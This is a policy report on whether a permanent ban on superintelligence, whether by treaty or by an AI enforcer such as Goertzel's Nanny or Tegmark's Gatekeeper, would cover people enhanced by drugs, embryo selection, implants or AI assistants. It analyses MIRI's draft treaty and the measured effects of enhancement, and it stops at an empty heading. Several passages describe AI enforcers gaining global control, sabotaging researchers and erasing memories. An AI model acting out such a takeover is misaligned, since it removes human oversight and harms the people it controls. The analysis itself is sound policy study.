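# Cognitive Enhancement and Brain-Computer Interfaces Under a Permanent AI Ban

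## Background: the ban, its enforcer and the enhanced person

A permanent AI ban is a prohibition on building certain kinds of artificial intelligence, intended to last for decades or longer. The usual target is superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Governments could enforce such a ban by treaty and inspection. Some writers have instead proposed a single powerful AI as the enforcer, with standing instructions to stop anyone from building a rival. Their proposals deal mostly with laboratories and computers, but people are also changing their own mental abilities through drugs, genetic selection, brain implants and AI assistants. An enforcer that runs for a century or two would eventually have to decide whether the ban covers some of those people or the machines attached to them.

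### Why one AI would stop all the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that if all the big players agreed not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, they would only delay the danger unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere on Earth. The graphics processors that run AI are widely available, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky therefore expects that within two years of the leading group becoming able to build an AI capable of destroying the world, five other groups will be able to do the same, with weaker groups following later. He also argues that a careful group would gain nothing by building only a weak, safe system, because a less careful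 group would catch up six months later.

He thinks a pivotal act would help, meaning a single step, taken with a powerful AI, that stops other people from building a dangerous one. His usual example is an AI that burns every graphics processor in the world. He does not recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how much power the step would take. He also holds that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could not stop every other AGI project.

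The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend), defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Most cards change nothing, because the dealing goes on. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would matter just as much, but Arbital adds that it would not necessarily be good. A permanent ban corresponds to this joker. The entry also lists preventing hostile superintelligences as a possible pivotal act, but adds that in the nice case the prevention is temporary.

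The plan is also provocative. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, point out that if the first such AI runs in the United States and has to stop a project in China, its opening move could count as an act of war. A rival who hears of the plan then has a reason to strike first. MIRI now asks governments to impose the ban. According to its *Announcing* (2026), it changed strategy in 2024 and has since campaigned for a global halt. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains its own definitions. Somebody would still have to enforce a treaty for as long as it lasts, and Turchin and colleagues think only a powerful global government could make a worldwide ban work. A plan that begins with diplomacy could therefore still end up using an AI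 enforcer.

An AI in this role would be, or come close to being, a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A singleton need not run daily life. Bostrom describes a machine that stays almost undetectable and only enforces a few background conditions, much as a modest AI enforcer would. Singletons are attractive because they can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

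### Two designs for an enforcer

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) set out one design in some detail. He imagined a machine that would watch over humanity while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence rapidly advances far beyond the human level). The AI Nanny would be "mildly" superhuman, which for Goertzel could mean as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, with links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other mandates. That last goal is not limited to AI, so it would also cover an enhanced person, or a method for producing one, if the Nanny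 judged either to be a threat to its work.

Goertzel gave the Nanny strong inhibitions against modifying its preprogrammed goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also be inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, people could launch the Nanny again. He hopes that after the handover some copies of himself would fuse with AI minds while others stayed much as he is now. The essay sets no rule for people who begin fusing with AI before the handover.

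When Goertzel argued for a temporary restraint on technology in 2011, he assumed that a permanent one was undesirable. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) allowed for both a Nanny that only delays the Singularity and one that prevents it forever.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* gives the main technical objection, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a fully benevolent superintelligence. One of those problems is defining exactly what counts as a forbidden mind. Turchin and colleagues describe simpler versions, the simplest being a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a universal ban on self-improving systems. Such a network might be easier to control, but it would apply whatever definition its builders gave it and have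 little ability to detect unusual cases. Under a literal reading of the ban, a person who uses software to improve their own brain implant is part of a self-improving system.

The physicist Max Tegmark came to the idea of an enforcer by considering brain implants. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) borrows a society from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* in which humans, cyborgs (people with machine parts) and uploads (minds running on computers) live together without property. Citizens can choose to join a network called Vertebrane through neural implants. Tegmark doubts that this society is stable, because Vertebrane keeps improving and might become superintelligent. Some members also live almost entirely in its virtual world. If they became uploads, little would stop them from expanding their minds until they set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement.

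His remedy is the Gatekeeper, a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence with as little interference as necessary. It would start by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers carried on, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage their work, if necessary using nanotechnology to quietly erase their progress from their computers and their memories. It would operate indefinitely and, having no other goal, would let humanity suffer or go extinct.

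*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, summarises the result as a world where robots slightly below human intelligence abound, human-machine cyborgs exist, and technological progress is permanently halted. Tegmark's book presents the permanent halt as an objection that critics could raise, for instance if spreading life through the cosmos turns out to require a superintelligence's help. The Gatekeeper allows individual cyborgs, but a network of them is one of the dangers it was meant to remove. Tegmark does not say how capable the network would have to become before the Gatekeeper intervened.

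### The enhanced person

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be. Four kinds are relevant to this report, and they differ in how much machinery they involve.

Cognitive enhancement drugs involve no AI. Doctors prescribe stimulants such as methylphenidate for attention disorders and modafinil for narcolepsy, and some healthy people take the same pills to study or stay awake. The effect fades as the body clears the drug.

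Genetic methods act before birth. In embryo selection, parents create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose among them using scores that add up many small statistical associations between genes and traits. Gene editing changes the DNA of a single embryo. Strictly speaking, selection doesn't raise anyone's abilities, because the parents have a different child instead, so a rule that compares a person before and after enhancement cannot be applied to it.

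A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Electrodes implanted on the motor cortex let people with paralysis move a cursor, and stimulators implanted deep in the brain ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The implanted hardware stays in place for years, but engineers can replace the software that interprets its signals at any time.

Someone who consults an AI assistant all day, giving it half-formed plans and getting back finished ones, can reach a point where nobody can tell which of them did which part of the work. The person and the assistant then form a closely coupled system, without an implant and perhaps without anybody having decided to build one.

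Most medical uses of these technologies restore a function, whereas enhancement takes a person beyond the normal human range. Suppose a stroke takes away a woman's speech and an implant lets her produce words again at an ordinary speaking rate. If an update later lets her compose text five times faster than any speaker, the implant has gone from restoring her speech to enhancing it. The electrodes would be the same and in the same place, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware could not detect the change.

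Many cases fall between those two. Arbital lists as borderline a widely used gene therapy that would bring anyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. About nine in ten people score below 120, so the therapy would raise the intelligence of most of humanity. Few of them would be recovering a lost function, and none would exceed the range that people already occupy. Whether this counts as exceeding the normal range depends on whether "normal" refers to the individual, the population before the therapy or the population after it.

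According to the same entry, an expensive method that added 5 IQ points, and did so unreliably in people who are already very smart, would not alter the long-run future. Enhancement that made the best enhanced humans qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones would itself be a pivotal act. Some advocates of a halt want it because it would give time for such enhancement. A footnote quoted in a discussion of MIRI's 2024 strategy reports that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not attempt AI alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first make smarter humans who can do the work. An enforcer that also stopped enhancement would defeat the purpose of a ban adopted for this reason.

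Other writers treat enhanced people as a form of AI. In their survey of ways to make AI safe worldwide, Turchin and colleagues include a class of solutions in which humans are part of the AI. One is a superintelligence that grows around a human core as a person adds neural implants and software tools. Another is a network of self-improving people joined by neural interfaces. They also list "genetic modification of humans for intelligence improvement" as a way AI could arise. A ban that defined AI this broadly could cover a person with no machine parts.

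### A definition that outlives its period

People who write a definition test it against the cases they know. In 1826, a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate, and a law of that year against superhuman computers would have applied to gifted clerks. Current rules will also become outdated. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that South Korean and Chinese frameworks both single out advanced AI systems at around 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the threshold counts the operations used to train a system. It is useful as long as dangerous AI comes from enormous training runs. It cannot sensibly be applied to a brain, which was not trained that way, or to an implant whose chip needed very little computation but whose wearer can outthink everyone else alive.

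A legislature can usually amend a threshold that no longer makes sense, but not under a fixed ban whose definitions are hard or impossible to change. An AI enforcer could keep such a ban fixed for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill describes how in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. The founders write a constitution and align an AGI to understand it and have enforcing it as its goal. They give the AGI the power to enforce it and store copies of the system in several places. Later systems will learn and change, so someone periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a country that, instead of relying on a supreme court, could summon the ghosts of the people who wrote its constitution and treat their answers as final.

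The founders had no view about cases they never imagined. An AI that faithfully preserves what they meant by "artificial" or "superhuman" must still decide how those words apply to a person whose memory runs half on neurons and half on silicon. The founders' intentions may not favour one answer over another, and whatever the AI decides becomes the rule. The AI Nanny's openness to correction helps only partly. Goertzel wanted it to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals, but this doesn't cover a goal that was wrong from the start. He considered the objection that somebody might spot a fatal flaw soon after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his whole answer was "Oops."

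Outside pressure would not help much either. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous policy, its citizens can leave, and its rivals can overtake it or serve as an example. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would lack these protections, and that with good enough surveillance a singleton might be stable forever.

Anyone who drafts or judges such a ban therefore has to decide, while mistakes can still be corrected, whether it covers enhanced people and, if so, which ones and at what point. They also have to consider how that decision would affect human development. Covering enhanced people could keep the human mind near its level when the ban was written, while exempting them may let people gradually become the kind of system that the ban forbids anyone to build.

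## Reading the ban: does its definition already cover an enhanced person?

MIRI has written the most detailed ban text available, in two versions. Its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two differ on who runs the ban and how much research it restricts, but they define AI in the same words. No article of the website version mentions drugs, embryos, implants or enhanced people, so an enforcer would have to rely on the general definitions.

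### One undefined adjective

Article II defines AI as a "computational system" that does work that requires thought, planning or learning, or that acts on the physical world, society or computer networks. It also covers systems that cope with unpredictable conditions or improve with experience. Nearly all of this is also true of people. Only the word "computational" could exclude them, and the ban doesn't define it.

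In everyday use, a computational system is a computer, something people build and program. Many cognitive scientists use the term more broadly, for anything that processes information, and they mean it literally when they say the brain computes. On the broad reading, every human being, enhanced or not, would count as an AI under the ban.

A court would almost certainly reject the argument that the ban's definition covers an enhanced person. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The ban defines "artificial intelligence", many of its other definitions concern chips, and its preamble is about preventing human extinction. Read this way, the definition doesn't cover a person who takes modafinil or one whose parents chose among embryos.

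The implant user is a harder case. The software that turns neural signals into words learns from data, so it is an AI by itself even on the narrow reading. The wearer and the software also form a system that performs cognitive tasks, and part of that system is an ordinary computer. The draft has no rule for where one system ends and another begins, or for how much of a system must be machinery. Someone who works all day with an AI assistant raises the same problem. Under the draft's wording, an enforcer could treat the assistant as the AI and the person as its user, or treat the pair as one AI.

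*An International Agreement* adapts its definition from Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the drafters' notes call it "possibly too broad". A wide definition does little harm in a whistleblower law, where it protects more employees, but in a ban it prohibits more things. The drafters want to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition, and they don't discuss people. One reason they keep the definition wide is that if the ban named only machine learning, researchers might race towards superintelligence by some other method.

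The draft's main offence is building artificial superintelligence, and being an AI is not an offence. The drafters define artificial superintelligence as an AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A person who isn't an AI therefore can't be a superintelligence, however capable drugs or genes have made them. If a person and their implant count as one AI, the pair could be a superintelligence, whichever of them supplied the ability.

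MIRI's draft doesn't define a baseline for "superhuman" either. As a precedent for banning a technology early, its drafters quote a treaty that does define its baseline, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The protocol protects "unenhanced vision" and explains that this means the naked eye or the eye with corrective devices, so a soldier in glasses still has unenhanced vision. A similar phrase in MIRI's draft could settle whether the humans in "superhuman" include those with implants.

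### What counts as training

No inspector can easily check whether a system could destroy humanity, so in practice the ban relies mainly on numerical limits. A training run is any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods (which adjust the parameters in small steps to reduce error) or by other search or learning methods. States must ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Smaller runs need no approval. Any further training of an AI that already existed when the ban took effect counts as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. The coalition of member states presumes that unauthorised development beyond these limits is aimed at superintelligence, regardless of the developer's actual intent.

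The draft's terms for AI training also fit the brain. It describes parameters as specifications of how information moves through a neural network, such as weights. Neuroscientists also use the term "synaptic weights" for how strongly one neuron's signal affects the next, and these weights change as a person learns. An enforcer that had already classed the brain as an AI would therefore find that schools conduct training runs. The words "an AI's parameters" rule this out only if the brain isn't an AI, which depends on the meaning of "computational system".

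On the ordinary reading, the limits don't apply to the drug user. A stimulant may help someone study, but no machine is learning. Embryo selection comes slightly closer, because choosing the highest-scoring embryo is a kind of search, but the parents are searching through genomes, and the future child's brain has no weights yet. The statistical model that produces the scores may well count as an AI under such a broad definition, but fitting it takes far less than 10^22 FLOP.

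For the implant user, the limits apply to the decoder, the software that interprets the brain's signals. Suppose it retrains for an hour every night on one Nvidia H100, the AI chip that the drafters use as their unit of computing power, at half the chip's rated speed. It would use about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP a night, or 6.5 × 10^20 a year. The decoder would pass the 10^22 reporting threshold after about 15 years if the nightly sessions count as one training run, but would never come close if each counts separately. The draft is unclear on this, and a developer of ordinary AI could exploit the same uncertainty by cutting one long run into many short ones.

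The coalition may also exempt medical technology from the training limits. An implant that restored a patient's speech would presumably qualify, but the exemption does not specify what happens if an update later turns it into an enhancement.

The user of an AI assistant has the most freedom. According to the drafters, by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using these models and try only to prevent large modifications. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, because it doesn't change a model's parameters. Fine-tuning an assistant to suit one person would count as post-training, but it would rarely approach 10^23 FLOP. The ban therefore limits changes to the assistant but not how a person works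 with it. Someone could spend forty years learning to think with a model, or work with a thousand copies of it, without a training run.

### Chips and research

The draft also requires any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. A single implant would have far less computing power than that. Some implants wouldn't even contain an AI chip under the draft's definition, which covers only circuits made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, because an implant can use an older one.

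Linked implants could exceed the limit, because the draft adds together the computing power of chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. If each implant had one hundredth of an H100's power, a network of just over 1,600 wearers would be over the limit. The coalition would then have to move the chips to a declared facility, a requirement obviously written for servers rather than for chips inside people's heads. Still, this clause comes nearest to covering the Vertebrane network that worried Tegmark, and it would apply because of the number of chips, regardless of what the members used them for.

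The research restrictions could affect implants much sooner. The If Anyone Builds It draft's list of restricted research includes designing more efficient AI chips and developing training methods suited to consumer hardware. An implant that runs a neural network inside the skull needs a very efficient chip, because waste heat damages tissue. A decoder that adapts at home needs training methods that work on a small device. An engineer with no interest in superintelligence could be doing restricted research by working on either. The coalition would have to classify the work as banned or as controlled, meaning that officials monitor it.

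The same list includes research into "computer artificial intelligence paradigms beyond machine learning". The word "computer" excludes drug trials and studies of the genetics of memory, which the word "artificial" fails to do in the main definition. A laboratory that studied how the cortex learns and then wrote software on the same principle would be covered, though until that last step most of its work may be the same as that of a laboratory that is excluded. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the 2025 agreement, the later clause is narrower. It restricts methods for training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase capability or greatly reduce the computation required, and it expressly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

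Both versions of MIRI's draft let the coalition change the limits and most of the definitions. If the draft worked as intended, officials could rule on implants when the first difficult one appeared. The gaps become serious if an AI takes over enforcement of a text like this one but has no power to revise it.

### Why nobody can simply look up the answer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this kind of gap in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that general words have an open texture, meaning that they are clear in central cases and unsettled at the edges. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule alone can't settle whether roller skates or a child's electric toy car count as vehicles.

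Hart gave two reasons for this. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are also indefinite. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park. They had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car, because the question hadn't come up. When it does, somebody has to choose between the two, and the choice makes the rule more definite.

Both reasons apply to "computational system". A language model in a data centre is a clear case, like the car. The drafters considered one borderline case, the spellchecker, and wanted to exclude it. They have weighed the danger of superintelligence against the usefulness of existing AI, but not against a paralysed person's wish for a faster implant.

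Lon Fuller, replying in 1958 to an earlier version of Hart's argument, objected that even the central cases depend on purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to stop them. Fuller's approach would exempt ordinary people from the broad reading of MIRI's definition, since a ban on superintelligence is not meant to regulate them. It helps enhanced people less, because if the purpose is to prevent any mind that could destroy humanity, a sufficiently powerful combination of person and machine falls within that purpose even where it is unclear whether the wording covers it. An enforcer guided by purpose might therefore apply the ban only to people it considers dangerous.

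Drafters can narrow the gap with better wording. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" designed to operate with some autonomy, which infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers an implant's decoder. A person with no implant is not machine-based on any natural reading, so the definition excludes drug users and people born after embryo selection more clearly than MIRI's wording does.

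Even so, in guidelines issued in 2025, the European Commission interpreted "machine-based" to include biological or organic systems if they provide computational capacity. This presumably refers to devices such as neurons grown in a dish and wired to a chip. Applying it to a patient would be perverse, but living tissue is no longer outside the definition just because it is alive. The Act's definition also leaves open whether a wearer and a decoder are one system or two.

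An uncertain definition is a smaller problem in the EU's AI Act than in a ban enforced by force. The Act imposes few or no obligations on most AI systems, and most of those it does impose fall on companies that supply or use them. A wrong classification usually leads to paperwork or a fine, and a court can correct it.

People who write rules for AI companies often prefer to cover too much rather than too little. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to decide which uses of computing power count as improving AI. They concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they would rather include harmless work than miss something that speeds up AI. That preference seems right when a mistake only wastes some computer time, but it is much harder to defend when the rule wrongly covers a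 person.

### Counting a brain in FLOP

An enforcer who took the broad reading anyway, and applied the training limits to anything that learns, whatever it is made of, would need an estimate of the brain's computing power. The usual source is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to estimating how much computation a model of the brain's mechanisms would need to perform the same tasks as the brain. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%.

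At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain reaches the ban's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 ÷ 10^15 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The same division gives the other figures.

| Assumed rate (FLOP per second) | Reaches 10^22 (reporting) | Reaches 10^23 (post-training ceiling) | Reaches 10^24 (prohibition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 32 years | 320 years | 3,200 years |
| 10^15 | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
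| 10^17 | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |

On the middle row, parents would have to report a baby at four months, and everybody would be in breach of the ban by the age of 32. On the bottom row, the breach would come in the first few months of life, and on the top row, nobody would live long enough to breach the ban. The chip limit gives equally strange results when applied to people. An H100's rated speed is 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, just under Carlsmith's middle figure, so a meeting of sixteen people would slightly exceed the largest cluster that the draft allows outside a declared facility.

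MIRI's draft counts only the training of AI, so it requires none of this. The example shows what would happen if an enforcer ignored what the thinking system was made of. The calculation uses Carlsmith's number for a purpose he didn't intend. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance. He did not assume that neurons carry out anything like floating-point operations, and he warned against treating any single figure as the brain's equivalent. The calculation also treats every second, awake or asleep, as training, because a brain has no separate phase of use without learning.

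Even if we knew exactly how much computation the brain performs, the total would depend on age and hardly at all on ability. A brilliant physicist and her least able classmate would reach the threshold at the same age. A drug that improved her concentration or genes her parents selected wouldn't noticeably change that age. But someone who had an H100 running beside their brain day and night from birth would reach 10^24 FLOP at about 16 instead of 32, even if the chip only did work unrelated to their thinking, such as calculating digits of pi.

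### A weak proxy even for machines

MIRI's *An International Agreement* uses computation only as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Its notes state a preference for limiting AI systems by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developers train it. The notes also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken about 2.4 × 10^26 at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

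Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave fresh evidence of the problem on 4 December 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, warned that a threshold of 10^26 by itself could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25.

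backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for treaties that depend on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more computation. He thinks the effect on treaties depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. His correction is fair, but a fixed limit would still have to remain right as that amount kept changing.

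Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is a more refined measure but has a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss, yet Radar Digital gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index as 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough because the companies measure loss on different data.

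These are all language models that run on similar chips, and ranking them by computation still works poorly. Computation would be a much worse guide to a mind that runs wholly or partly on neurons. MIRI's justification for using it, that nobody can test a model before it exists, is also weaker for enhanced people. It holds for a child whose parents are still choosing among embryos, but an adult who has taken a drug or received an implant can take a test.

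## Measuring what drugs and genetic selection add

Researchers have tested cognitive drugs on adults for decades, so anyone who drafts or judges the rule can start from measured gains. The first children born after embryo selection are still young, and every figure for what it adds to intelligence comes from a model.

### What a pill adds

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies of modafinil, methylphenidate and d-amphetamine in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* The participants, who were healthy and had slept normally, took either a drug or a placebo before tests of memory, attention and self-control. The researchers expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between the drug and placebo averages divided by the spread of the scores. Modafinil had an overall effect of 0.12 and methylphenidate 0.21, while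 d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and 0.21 to about the 58th.

On the IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, these effects would be worth about 2 and 3 points. That conversion is generous. Methylphenidate's average came mainly from recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), and a person who remembers more words from a list doesn't necessarily reason better. Roberts and colleagues also used the highest dose in each study and, where they had a choice, the test closest to the drug's peak in the blood. Their figures therefore measure short-term effects under favorable conditions, not the effects of years of use.

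*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020) reports a small trial in which 48 men each took a placebo on one day and methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. The 16 men on methylphenidate recalled about 21 of 72 words a day later, compared with 14 after the placebo, but their logical reasoning did not improve significantly. Modafinil made no significant difference to any test. With only 16 men per drug, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.12.

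These tests are short and simple, and an enforcer would care more about performance on hard problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) used the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving this class of problems. Forty adults took a placebo in one session and a different drug in each of three other sessions, without knowing which was which.

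The drugs made participants work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on the placebo. They still found the best answer only about half the time, and the average value of their answers fell slightly. They gained less each time they moved an item in or out of the knapsack, apparently because they started from a more random selection. Participants who gained the most per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and the weaker ones to rise above it. This is one trial of single, fairly high doses, but if the result holds up, stimulants would do least for the people most capable of building a superintelligence.

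The latest trial, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), comes closer to the way students use these pills. In it, 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The differences were not significant, and Sambeth and colleagues conclude that the drug doesn't help. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because both drug groups scored a little higher than the placebo group (39.4 and 40.9 points against 37.8, out of 72), and groups of about 25 can't reliably detect an effect of 0.21.

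Modafinil helps people more when they are short of sleep. The review *Sleep deprivation* (2026) reports that 400 mg significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. It adds that repeated doses may not prevent a decline during longer periods without sleep, and could make people overconfident. A laboratory could perhaps use modafinil to help its staff work longer, but it could get the same hours by hiring a few more people.

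### The expected gain from choosing an embryo

To compare embryos, a clinic removes a few cells from each one five to seven days after fertilisation and a laboratory reads their DNA. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) explains that a polygenic score weights each genetic variant by how strongly it is associated with the trait. Most of these variants are associated with the trait only because they lie close to unknown causal variants on the chromosome, and people usually inherit the two together.

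The expected gain depends on how many embryos the parents have and how well the score predicts IQ. Let R² be the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. Across the whole population, the predicted part of IQ then has a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. Embryos from the same couple vary less than that. They are siblings, and if people choose partners without regard to the score, only half of its variance occurs between siblings. The standard deviation among a couple's embryos is therefore 15 × √(R² ÷ 2). If E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean, on average, then:

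Expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score predicts 5% of the variation in IQ, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points over an embryo picked at random. The table also gives results for a score that predicts 19%, the highest figure a company has announced for comparisons within families.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain if R² = 0.05 | Gain if R² = 0.19 |
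|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 points | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 points | 15.0 points |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Going from ten to a thousand, which no couple could produce today, only about doubles the gain.

Karavani and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points. They tested their model by simulating embryos from real people's genomes. The estimate assumes a choice among five embryos, according to the research group's *Questions and answers on our paper* (Carmi Lab). The Scientist's *Selecting Embryos for IQ, Height Not Currently Practical* gives about three points for ten embryos. In the formula,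 both results correspond to an R² of roughly 4%.

The 19% comes from Nucleus Genomics, an American company that presented new prediction models in September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company advertises an expected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, which is the gap between the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. Couples without the scores would not deliberately choose the lowest, so an average embryo is a better baseline. Against that baseline, the expected advantage is about 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives.

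Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, which matters more than how many variants the model includes. Lin (2026) reports in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* that the best scores for cognitive and educational outcomes explain up to 18% of the differences between people, but most such studies compare unrelated people. Those scores can predict well partly because unrelated people differ in ancestry or upbringing, which siblings share. A company that used a figure from unrelated people in the formula could promise parents more than it can deliver.

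Measurement error in the IQ test also complicates the comparison. If a score predicts 12% of the variation in results on a short test, and only 60% of that variation reflects lasting ability, with the rest due to luck on the day, then the score would predict 20% of the variation in ability. The expected gain from selecting among ten embryos would rise from 5.7 points to 7.3. The correction is legitimate because parents want ability rather than test results, but about 1.6 points of the predicted gain would depend on an estimate of the test's reliability.

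All of these figures are averages. Studies find that siblings' IQs have a correlation of roughly 0.5, which means two siblings differ by about 12 points on average. Choosing among ten embryos raises IQ by less than that on average. At the same correlation, a genetic score as accurate as the one Nucleus reports would identify the sibling with the higher IQ about 64% of the time. Height is easier to predict, but when the Carmi Lab examined families with about ten children each, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

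In practice the gain would usually be smaller. Many couples, especially older ones, have fewer than five usable embryos. If the best of ten embryos doesn't lead to a birth, the gain from the next best is 4.6 points instead of 7.1. Couples who also select for health give up some of the gain in intelligence. People tend to marry others like themselves, which can make their embryos more alike. The scores are also considerably less accurate for people of non-European ancestry.

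Better genetic scores would increase the gain from choosing among sibling embryos, but only up to a limit. Even if a score predicted half of all variation in IQ, selecting from ten embryos would add only 11.5 points. No single round of selection comes near the 30 to 50 points that people often have in mind when they speak of human intelligence amplification.

### Repeating the selection, or editing instead

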